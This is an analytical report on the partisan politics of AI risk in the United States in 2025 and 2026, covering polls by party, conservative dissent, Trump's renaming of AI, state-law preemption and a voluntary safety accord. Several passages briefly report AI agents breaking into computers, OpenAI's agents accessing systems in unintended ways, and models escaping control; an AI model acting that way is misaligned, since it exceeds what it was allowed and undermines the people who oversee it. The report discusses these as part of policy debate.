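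The study is good evidence that well-connected people took a large part in the backlash. It can't show how large a part, because Johnston searched for posts that fitted the story he was studying. His search would have missed a sceptic with a few hundred followers who used different words, as well as the much larger number of people who ignored the subject. To measure the industry's share of all criticism, he would have needed a random sample of posts about AI risk.

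The timing doesn't prove coordination either. More than 170 million people had seen Coxon's thread, and people who had disagreed with him for years would naturally reply in the same week. Supporters of AI safety also became louder at the same time. Shared instructions or payments would be better evidence, as would identical wording posted by several accounts before any of them could have copied another.

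Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that presses AI companies to keep their safety promises, so he has a side in the dispute. He admits that his own side has many well-funded groups and that they deserve scepticism too. He concludes that the charge of running a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". That is fair, but it has the same limit as Sacks's charge, because an argument about liability law doesn't get worse when a venture capitalist pays someone to repeat it.

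### Conservatives who disagreed

Some conservatives refused to follow the President. In *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, published in The American Conservative two days after the posts, Nicastro (2026) was sympathetic to Coxon and Amodei and sarcastic about Trump. Until the White House joined in, he had hoped the country might for once deal with a problem before it became serious, since nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies had asked for help in pacing the technology and Bannon and Sanders had just headlined the same conference.

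Nicastro describes officials, influencers, congressional Republicans and Palantir executives converging on the argument that America must beat China, and on effective altruism as a common enemy. He thought they were "test-driving" it as a bogeyman they could blame for any doubt about unrestrained AI. Johnston's complaint is similar, but Nicastro has no stake in the AI safety movement and many reasons to want Trump's coalition to succeed.

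Ten days later, his fellow senior editor Andrew Day published *The Left Is Right About AI* in The American Conservative. Day begins by admitting, with embarrassment, that he agrees with Ezra Klein, a liberal New York Times columnist he usually attacks. Klein had said that the world's physical infrastructure now depends on computer code, that AI agents move through that code more easily than people do, and that the agents are not behaving reliably. Day thought the last point had been speculation until the Hugging Face attack showed it was true.

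Day's argument is useful because he accepts much of what the President's supporters say about the people who warn of AI risk. He thinks Klein has promoted several left-wing panics, and he is willing to suppose that Amodei is a weird guy. But he doesn't see why either point should decide what conservatives think about a machine that breaks into computers. He also argues that conservatives should join the debate because, if AI turns out to be as dangerous as Klein fears, they will not want left-wingers to have designed every available solution.

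Neither man speaks for the movement, or even the magazine. Day writes that the magazine's executive director and several regular contributors disagree with him, and that a right-wing consensus against "AI doomerism" was forming around them. He was also struck that an attack that should have alerted people to the danger had made it harder to discuss, because the attack led to Amodei's essay, which started a fight between the parties.

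### From "hoax" to "super intelligence"

Trump spent much of the autumn trying to rename AI. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told the United Nations on 22 September that American documents would call AI "super intelligence" and that he would encourage it, not rein it in. He disliked the word "artificial" because he thought it made the intelligence sound fake. A week later he signed an executive order to replace the old term, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of a new era.

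By late October Trump was promising to ban "AI" from all relevant documents, and in early November he declared himself "100 percent in favor" of super intelligence, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). On 28 November he scolded a Fox News presenter for saying "artificial intelligence". *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory.

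The new name makes the debate harder to follow. People who study AI risk use "superintelligence" to mean a future system far more capable than any human, which Yudkowsky and Sanders want governments to ban. Trump uses the word for all AI, including systems that millions of people already use at work. A voter who understands the word his way could easily think that Sanders wants to ban chatbots.

His language about danger also became milder. Head Topics' *Trump Touts US Lead in Super Intelligence at ASEAN-US Summit in Manila* (2026) quotes him telling South-East Asian leaders on 17 November that "we have to be careful with it like everything else". Two days later, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, China, he said the technology was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements", and that his government would have to manage those very carefully.

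He then rejected regulation, but reports disagree about which kind. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports that he opposed any form of "robust" regulation, which would include strict American laws as well as treaties. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*, which draws on Fox News, gives the word as "globalist". The second version seems more likely, given his audience and his long-standing objection to international supervision. He added that he would not allow anything to "control or stifle" the technology.

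Trump kept only partly to the "hoax" line. He had told Huang that "the whole thing is a hoax", but he was now telling foreign leaders to be careful. He did not say what the bad elements were. He could have meant fraud or cyberattacks, which he had never called imaginary, and he did not withdraw what he had said about machines taking over. His policy also changed less than his tone did, and while Amodei spent November proposing principles for legislation, Trump was still promising the states that data centres would make them rich.

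## What polls and experiments show about party and AI risk

Trump's posts of 14 September 2026 gave Republican voters a clear reason to reject warnings about AI. It is hard to tell whether they did, because hardly any pollsters asked the same question before and after the posts and reported the answers by party. Other surveys show how far apart the parties already were that September and which party had moved.

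A hypothetical poll shows why both the partisan gap and each party's level of support matter. Suppose a pollster asks in June whether companies should have to test powerful AI models before releasing them, and 70 per cent of Democrats and 60 per cent of Republicans say yes. The partisan gap is 10 points, but most people in each party want the tests. In October, 72 per cent of Democrats and 48 per cent of Republicans say yes. The gap has grown to 24 points, which is polarisation, and Republicans account for nearly all of the increase. If Democrats had instead risen to 84 per cent while Republicans stayed at 60, the gap would be the same size, but Republicans would not have turned against the tests.

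If the pollster interviewed 400 people from each party in each survey, random error alone could easily shift either party's figure by up to 7 points between the two. The Republicans' 12-point fall is therefore probably real, but the Democrats' 2-point rise could be chance. Many national polls interview only about 1,000 people, so they include no more than a few hundred Republicans.

### Concern about AI in general

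Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked whether people feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. For several years Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they did, but by June 2025 the gap had gone. A reposted Pew text, *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), reports that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited, counting independents who lean towards a party as its supporters. People may worry less about a new technology when their own party is in government, but many other things changed in those years too.

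In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, a group that runs psychological studies, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on how worried people were about AI overall. All the personal characteristics in its analysis, including politics, age and sex, together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in concern.

By the spring of 2026 Democrats were clearly more worried about AI than Republicans, though the size of the gap depended on which answers were counted. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March and found that 49 per cent of Democrats and 28 per cent of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI, a gap of 21 points. Including those who were "somewhat concerned" raises the figures to 89 and 78 per cent and narrows the gap to 11 points. A writer could therefore use the same poll to present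 AI as a partisan issue or as a shared worry.

An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters a few weeks earlier found a similar gap. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of Democrats had negative feelings about AI, compared with 33 per cent of Republicans, and that another 33 per cent of Republicans had positive feelings. But the parties were much closer when the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 people in February and March how AI would affect the country over the next decade. In its *AI W38 Topline* (2026), 45 per cent of Democrats and 38 per cent of Republicans expected a negative effect. Answers to a question about feelings may also reflect what people think of the executives and politicians they associate with AI, which could explain why the parties differ more on that question than on one about the future.

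The gap between the parties seems to have grown mostly because Democrats became more worried about AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that 63 per cent of 1,001 registered voters polled in December 2025 were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. Worry had risen by 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents. Since the overall rise was only 7 points, worry must have risen much less among Republicans, if it rose at all. The gap was therefore already growing nine months before Trump called the danger a hoax.

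### Existential risk

The longest polling trend on existential risk starts on 3 April 2023, when YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might end the human race. Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent were somewhat concerned.

In 2023, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to be concerned about AI ending humanity, by 45 per cent to 42. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published by 15 September 2026, reports that 61 per cent of liberals were now concerned, while conservatives were almost unchanged at 44 per cent. The gap is now 17 points because liberals became more worried.

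This is the best evidence that worry about extinction is becoming a left-wing concern, and it partly supports the President's description. But conservatives were about as worried as they had been three years earlier, so it doesn't support the claim that Republicans have turned against the warnings. Liberals and conservatives are also not the same groups as Democrats and Republicans, because many moderates vote for one party or the other.

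Trump's posts came too late to have influenced the answers much. Jacob Coxon's resignation a week earlier might have alarmed some liberals, but it probably did not create the gap. When YouGov asked a similar question early in 2026, 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned that "a technology", not necessarily AI, would end the human race.

A Politico poll by the London firm Public First, which questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, found more agreement. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the results by 2024 presidential vote. Among Trump voters, 61 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17 per cent who thought it almost certain and 17 per cent who saw a significant risk. Among Democratic voters the total was 72 per cent, also including 17 per cent who thought it almost certain. Most Trump voters therefore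 shared this fear to some degree, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is a Democratic hoax.

Answers to questions about extinction also depend heavily on the wording. In late September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But at the end of May, only 22 per cent of people surveyed by YouGov (2026) agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 50 per cent disagreed. Coxon's warning and the attack on Hugging Face came between the two surveys, but most of the difference probably comes from the questions. People could be concerned about extinction while thinking it unlikely, whereas agreeing with Yudkowsky meant accepting that superintelligence would certainly kill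 everyone. A large majority of Americans can therefore worry about extinction without accepting the strongest doomers' view of it.

In the same September survey, Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming it.

### Regulation and trust

Most Republicans want more regulation of AI, though they are less keen on it than Democrats. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 80 per cent of Democrats, 61 per cent of independents and 58 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, the centre's summary of an earlier wave, also reports majorities in every group.

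Voters are more divided over a pause. In the Politico poll, 58 per cent of Democratic voters wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 28 per cent wanted it to continue. Trump voters were split, with 44 per cent for a pause and 40 per cent against. Many of them evidently see at least a moderate risk to humanity but still oppose a pause, perhaps because they fear China more or doubt that it would work.

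Safety standards have much broader support. Quinnipiac found in late September that 86 per cent of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9 per cent were opposed and the rest gave no opinion. If Republicans made up 30 per cent of the sample, a little over half of them would be in favour even if they accounted for the entire 14 per cent who didn't support the standards. Some Democrats and independents must have been opposed or undecided, so the true share of Republicans in favour was almost certainly higher. Quinnipiac released these figures more than two weeks after Trump's posts.

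The tech right's main argument, that America must race because China will, has only partly persuaded people. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China. But people also generally wanted to slow AI down, though very few wanted to stop it altogether. It would be hard for a policy to slow AI down and keep America ahead unless China slowed down too. These opinions did not closely follow party or age. People who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways too.

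In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters chose developing AI carefully over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Democrats were more likely to make that choice, but a majority of Republicans did too.

A person can want AI regulated and still doubt that the government can do it effectively. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 44 per cent of American adults trust their country at least somewhat to regulate AI effectively, while 47 per cent have little or no trust. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 per cent of voters lack confidence in the federal government's ability to do so. That share has hardly changed since 2023, when Biden was president, so distrust of regulators is more than a reaction to Trump.

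Trump's presidency may still affect which party doubts the government's handling of AI. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found that most Democrats and independents doubted that policy would ensure the proper use of AI, while Republicans were divided. In the December Fox poll, only 11 per cent of voters thought the president should oversee AI, while 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress. Nine months later, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

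### Data centres

Opposition to local data centres is strong in both parties. YouGov's survey at the end of May found that 64 per cent of Democrats, 63 per cent of independents and 52 per cent of Republicans would oppose one in their community, while 34 per cent of Republicans would support one. By August, 75 per cent of the public opposed local data centres, according to a Heatmap survey cited in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, although different pollsters' totals are not strictly comparable.

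The 12-point gap in YouGov's survey is much smaller than the 28-point gap the New York Times and Siena found in September, when they asked likely voters about building AI data centres without specifying where. Timing may explain some of the difference, but the question probably matters too. People who imagine noise and a higher electricity bill can form an opinion without guidance from politicians. A question about construction in general is closer to asking whether the AI industry should grow, and people may be more willing to follow their party on that.

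An Associated Press poll published on 16 September found the same contrast. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that about 60 per cent of voters in each party supported limits on new data centres. But about two thirds of Democrats, up from about half in 2025, were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with about 4 in 10 Republicans. Democrats and Republicans may want the same limits for different reasons, and a politician who justified the limits only on climate grounds would probably lose some Republicans who already supported them.

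In March, Quinnipiac asked opponents of local data centres for their reasons. Seventy-two per cent chose electricity costs, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise. Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so nobody could choose fear of extinction. The figures are therefore not evidence against Trump's claim that people who oppose data centres and people who fear extinction are the same.

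### Before and after 14 September

Quinnipiac repeated one question with the same wording. In March, 55 per cent of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in late September 53 per cent did. Neither Coxon's warning nor Trump's reply moved the national figure much. But the published summary of the September survey does not break this answer down by party, so the parties could have moved in opposite directions without changing the average.

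Party figures are available only for questions that are similar, not identical. YouGov asked about the pace of AI at the end of May, and the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked a similar question in a poll that the Los Angeles Times reported on 8 October in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac's March question about concern can be compared with one in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which asked from 18 to 21 September how serious the risks of AI were.

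| Opinion | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC in Los Angeles Times, October | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 points |
| Very concerned about AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, 19–23 March | 49% | 28% | 21 points |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, 18–21 September | 53% | 29% | 24 points |

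The answers about pace look very much like a response to Trump. The overall share who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in both polls, at 65 and 64 per cent, but the Republican share was about 16 points lower in October. The answers about concern and risk suggest that Republicans' views on those questions hardly changed.

Neither comparison is reliable, because the questions and the pollsters differ. About 12 per cent of YouGov's respondents gave no opinion on the pace of AI, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose an answer. This difference should have made the October figures higher, so it cannot explain why the Republican figure was lower. The pollsters may also have drawn different samples of Republicans or differed in how they counted independents who lean towards a party.

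Both comparisons may be roughly right. Trump may have persuaded moderately worried Republicans that AI is moving at about the right speed, without changing the minds of those who were already very worried. Repeating YouGov's question about pace would help settle this. Until then, it is unclear whether he changed many minds, but about half of Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast. According to the Los Angeles Times, most Republicans also thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control.

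Some polls appear to show voters changing their minds about which party is better on AI. In NBC's survey in early March, 20 per cent chose Republicans and 19 per cent chose Democrats, while most said neither or that both were about the same. Fox News (2026) found Democrats ahead by 51 to 46 in April, a lead within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported on 15 September that Republicans had a small edge in the New York Times/Siena poll. Two weeks later, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) showed Democrats ahead on AI by 42 to 29.

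Democrats' 13-point lead on AI in the Quinnipiac poll may reflect a general preference for Democrats rather than a swing of more than 13 points in two weeks, though such a swing would fit a backlash against Trump's posts. Quinnipiac's respondents preferred Democrats on all seven issues it asked about, even immigration, and by a 12-point margin wanted them to win the House. A similar lead on AI would be expected whether or not respondents had thought about AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that in October only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on AI, and that about 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party on it.

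### How much attention voters paid

Until September most voters cared about AI much less than their answers about its dangers might suggest. In a survey in May and June 2026 by The Argument, a political magazine, about a quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. At least three quarters of the people who thought extinction likely must have ranked two other issues above AI. They might have thought extinction was far off, or that no politician could do anything about it. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing the results for the magazine, asked what would make people care more and worried that "the answer to that question is a crisis".

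Coxon's resignation seems to have had that effect without a catastrophe. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic data firm, which found that the issue's salience rose more in one week that September than in the whole previous year. He doesn't give the size of the rise. If only 6 per cent of voters cared strongly about AI in June, even a doubling would leave AI well behind the cost of living. The comparison also doesn't show which party's voters started paying attention, or whether they were still doing so a month later.

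Quinnipiac found at the end of September that 71 per cent of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI. Voters give up nothing by stating that preference in a survey, but on election day they might have to reject a candidate who agrees with them on taxes or abortion, and far fewer people would do that for AI.

### Experiments with cues and wording

An experiment could separate Trump's influence from everything else that happened in September, which polls cannot easily do. Researchers would randomly split Republicans into two groups, describe the same safety bill to both, and tell only one group that Trump opposes it. Any difference in support beyond chance would come from being told his position. They could test the effect of the word "doomer" in the same way, by attributing a warning to "AI researchers" for one group and to "AI doomers" for the other.

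Nobody seems to have published an experiment on the word "doomer", so claims about how much it influences voters are guesses. The best evidence about party cues comes from other subjects, such as the climate experiment by Merkley and Stecula, in which people seemed to react against the other party's leaders. Party cues might have less effect on opinions about AI, since Republican leaders disagree about it, or more, since many voters have only recently formed an opinion.

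If about half of Republicans supported the bill, an experiment of this kind would need roughly 1,600 Republicans in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point change. By comparison, Quinnipiac's March survey had 1,397 adults of all parties. A small study that found no effect would therefore be weak evidence that there was none.

In 2023 YouGov tested whether reading arguments affected support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. One group saw only the question, a second also read the case for a pause, and a third read arguments on both sides. Support was 58, 61 and 60 per cent respectively. People evidently needed little prompting to favour a pause, and the arguments hardly changed the result. But the experiment did not test party cues, and it took place before most politicians had taken a position.

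In a 2026 survey, YouGov asked people whether they agreed with several statements about AI without telling them who had made them. One came from Pope Leo XIV, who had written that AI cannot know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean, and 83 per cent agreed. People who disliked the Pope agreed with his ideas about as often as people who liked him. A full cue experiment would also have included a second group that saw his name, which would have let YouGov measure whether knowing the source made his critics less likely to agree.

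### A comparison with Germany

Americans may also disagree more when AI safety includes social goals. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States about four ways companies could adjust their AI systems' output: making it more accurate, preventing harmful answers such as instructions for building weapons, correcting bias, and deliberately showing the world as it ought to be. People in both countries most supported accuracy and safety, and Americans supported all four more than Germans did.

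Political ideology mattered more in the United States than in Germany on the last aim, showing an ideal world. This fits the history of the American argument, in which Andreessen and Sacks won sympathy on the right by treating safety work as part of an effort to make AI "woke". The study suggests that people distinguish between safety and "woke" AI when a pollster asks about them separately. It did not cover loss of control of AI, so it cannot show whether Germans are less divided over existential risk.

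### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

One might expect politicians to take sides before their voters do. The earliest detailed evidence comes from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a survey of elected county, municipal and township officials before and after the release of ChatGPT. It covered 524 officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later.

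In 2022, 75 per cent of Democratic officials and 43 per cent of Republican officials agreed that the government should regulate AI. In 2023, the figures were 84 and 68 per cent. Hatz and colleagues describe the officials as polarised. The parties did differ in both years, but the gap halved, from 32 points to 16, because support rose much more among Republicans.

The Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations of most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of remedies such as safety rules, audits of hiring software and higher corporate taxes. A Republican official could share a Democrat's worry that AI would increase surveillance or destroy jobs and still distrust a new regulator. The parties had this ordinary disagreement about the role of government before anyone in the White House called the worry a hoax.

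Ordinary voters did not answer the same questions, so the study does not show that officials were more divided than the public. The nearest comparison weakly suggests that officials were less divided. The gap among officials was 16 points in 2023, while the Annenberg centre found a gap of 22 points among the public in 2026, though the questions and years differed. Both waves of the officials' survey came before the Republican platform of July 2024, when the party's national leaders first condemned Biden's AI rules as left-wing.

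## What the framing has done to laws and elections

The House passed Trump's 2025 budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. This was a form of preemption, in which a federal rule overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject, but Congress had no federal AI law to put in their place. On 1 July, a month after David Sacks told his podcast audience that left-wing donors were behind the fear of AI, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

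### The 99 to 1 vote

Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, led the push for the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that Sacks supported it and that it was the top priority for technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. The bill needed only a simple majority, so Republicans could have passed the moratorium without any Democratic votes.

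The moratorium on state AI laws failed because Republicans disagreed with one another. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Democrats and hardline Republicans had formed a rare alliance against Senator Ted Cruz, who supported it. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee announcement by the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress also objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, feared that states would lose their laws on children's online safety and privacy. According to Inside Privacy, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws. The deal collapsed, and she joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the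 whole provision.

Senators agreed less than the final count suggests. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once he had lost, and a vote on the five-year compromise might have been close. But the opposition clearly came from both parties and had little to do with extinction. Cantwell, for example, talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars.

Cruz did explain the defeat in partisan terms. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that he blamed China, the governor of California and "radical left-wing groups", which he accused of using Democratic states' rules to impose "woke AI". He left out the Republican governors. He complained about "woke AI" rather than doomers, and evidently did not persuade enough Republicans to save the moratorium.

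### The order against state laws

In December 2025, after Congress had declined to put preemption into a second bill, Trump tried to restrain the states by executive order. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the "onerous" ones, and states with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money.

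Trump gave three reasons for the order: fifty sets of rules are hard for start-ups to follow, some states force "ideological bias" into AI models, and some state laws reach beyond the state's borders. His example of bias was a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms. The order contains nothing about doomers, effective altruists or catastrophic risk.

It could still affect laws about catastrophic risk. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) includes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both cover the safety of the most advanced models, among the laws the Commerce Department might list. The Republican platform's complaint about left-wing ideas in Biden's order had similarly extended to the order's safety tests.

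An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and by March the task force had not sued anyone. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite his warnings.

Republican legislators had more reason to listen. Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026) describes a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, that would have required the largest developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, assess their models' risks and report certain incidents. In February 2026 the White House sent a one-page memo that called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda" but gave no legal reasons. The memo used no label, but it was still a party cue, because it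 meant that Utah's Republicans would be opposing the President if they voted for the bill. Fiefia had already objected to Trump's order on conservative grounds, citing states' rights and the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government.

### Preemption in exchange for federal rules

The White House asked Congress for a permanent solution on 20 March 2026. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) explains that the White House framework would override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and rely on existing agencies and industry standards rather than create a new AI regulator. States could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers, and could decide where companies build data centres.

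Blackburn, who had helped kill the moratorium, proposed a bill that combined preemption with protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". The bill may have been consistent with her earlier position, since she had objected to removing state protections without replacing them.

Democrats were more hostile. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Releases AI Regulation Framework to Congress* (2026) reports that a group of House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal the December order, and that Gavin Newsom accused the administration of "running a con". Preemption was becoming more partisan than it had been in July 2025, though the dispute was mostly over whether the states or Washington should make the rules.

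In June the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan proposed a compromise. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that their draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months, while freezing state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that an AI safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected it within hours, apparently caring more about keeping the state laws than about requiring audits of the leading companies. They should have been keen on the audits if they were simply the party of AI doom.

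### Sacks against Wiles and Bessent

Everyone in the sharpest dispute of 2026 was advising the same Republican president, so party differences cannot explain it. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that officials spent months preparing an order requiring lengthy government reviews of AI models. Trump dropped it in May. Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, told others that Sacks had talked him out of it in a last-minute call.

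Wiles and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, were unhappy, and Bessent worried that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banks. They persuaded Trump to sign a slimmer version, the June order that asked companies to submit models for a voluntary 30-day review. Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) says the company could not check its users' citizenship, so it had to block everyone. The administration was willing to restrict a model abruptly when it saw a threat to national security, but not to require routine reviews.

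Anthropic's Mythos model frightened officials in the spring because they realised attackers could use it, and one called it a "red flashing light". After the attack on Hugging Face in July, they also feared models that nobody controlled. Wiles, Bessent and others met almost daily to discuss possible safeguards, so some of the people closest to Trump were privately working on a danger he would soon call a hoax. They worried mainly about banks, power and water supplies, and biological weapons, which are more immediate concerns than human extinction.

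Another plan failed in August. Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body to set safety standards, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. Many executives liked the idea, but Trump did not approve it after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk each spoke to him against it. They asked who would sit on the body and feared that it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

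Sacks publicly called the proposal a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him predicting that models would wait years for approval and that China would win. These arguments about delay and regulatory capture don't require calling anyone a doomer. But Sacks had been telling Republicans for more than a year that requests for AI regulation were part of a scheme, and Vice President Vance seemed to share the suspicion. In September, Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt "a little bit like a bit of a Trojan horse".

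### Data centres

Governors' positions on data centres crossed party lines. Ron DeSantis, a Republican, wanted to limit them, while Gretchen Whitmer, a Democrat, was courting the industry. The Trump administration left most data-centre regulation to the states. In his December order, Trump ruled out asking Congress to preempt state laws on data centres, except through general permitting reforms, and the March framework protected local zoning.

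On 29 September Trump told reporters that technology executives had agreed to win over opponents of data centres by giving more money to local schools or reducing energy costs. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) quotes his prediction that data centres would be "very popular". Two weeks earlier he had blamed opposition to them on a conspiracy that pleased only China. Offering residents money for schools makes more sense if they have ordinary local complaints than if they are part of a conspiracy.

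### The September accord

Trump made that prediction after a White House lunch at which he and the technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety. That morning he had promised never to "stifle" the technology. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) sets out what each company agreed to do:

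- monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too
- appoint a committee of its own board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI's agents had done this in July. Trump had dismissed the idea that AI would take over, but the document he signed asks companies to guard against a small-scale version of it.

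The accord has no legal force, though it allows for its steps to become law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would choose about ten people to oversee it. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing". Shri Narayanan, also at the university, thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation.

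Zuckerberg, who had helped stop Hassabis's standards body a month earlier, called the accord a significant step forward. The accord gave Amodei a version of the outside checks he wanted but nothing to slow development. He told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

### Amodei's November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei asked for laws. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists his five proposals. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would also examine the model, and the government could block it. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A powerful new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successor, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

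Sacks called this "regulatory capture". Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, quotes him saying the rules are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. He is right about fixed costs, but small developers would pay them only if the law covered their models, and Amodei was outlining legislation for frontier models. Still, some safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter, so Sacks has some reason to expect pressure for wider rules.

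He could have found better evidence in a draft bill that Anthropic gave to a few congressional offices and that leaked in the autumn. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* explains that, under the bill, the government could stop a model only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and only federal judges in Washington could order a halt. AI companies might pay the evaluators' salaries.

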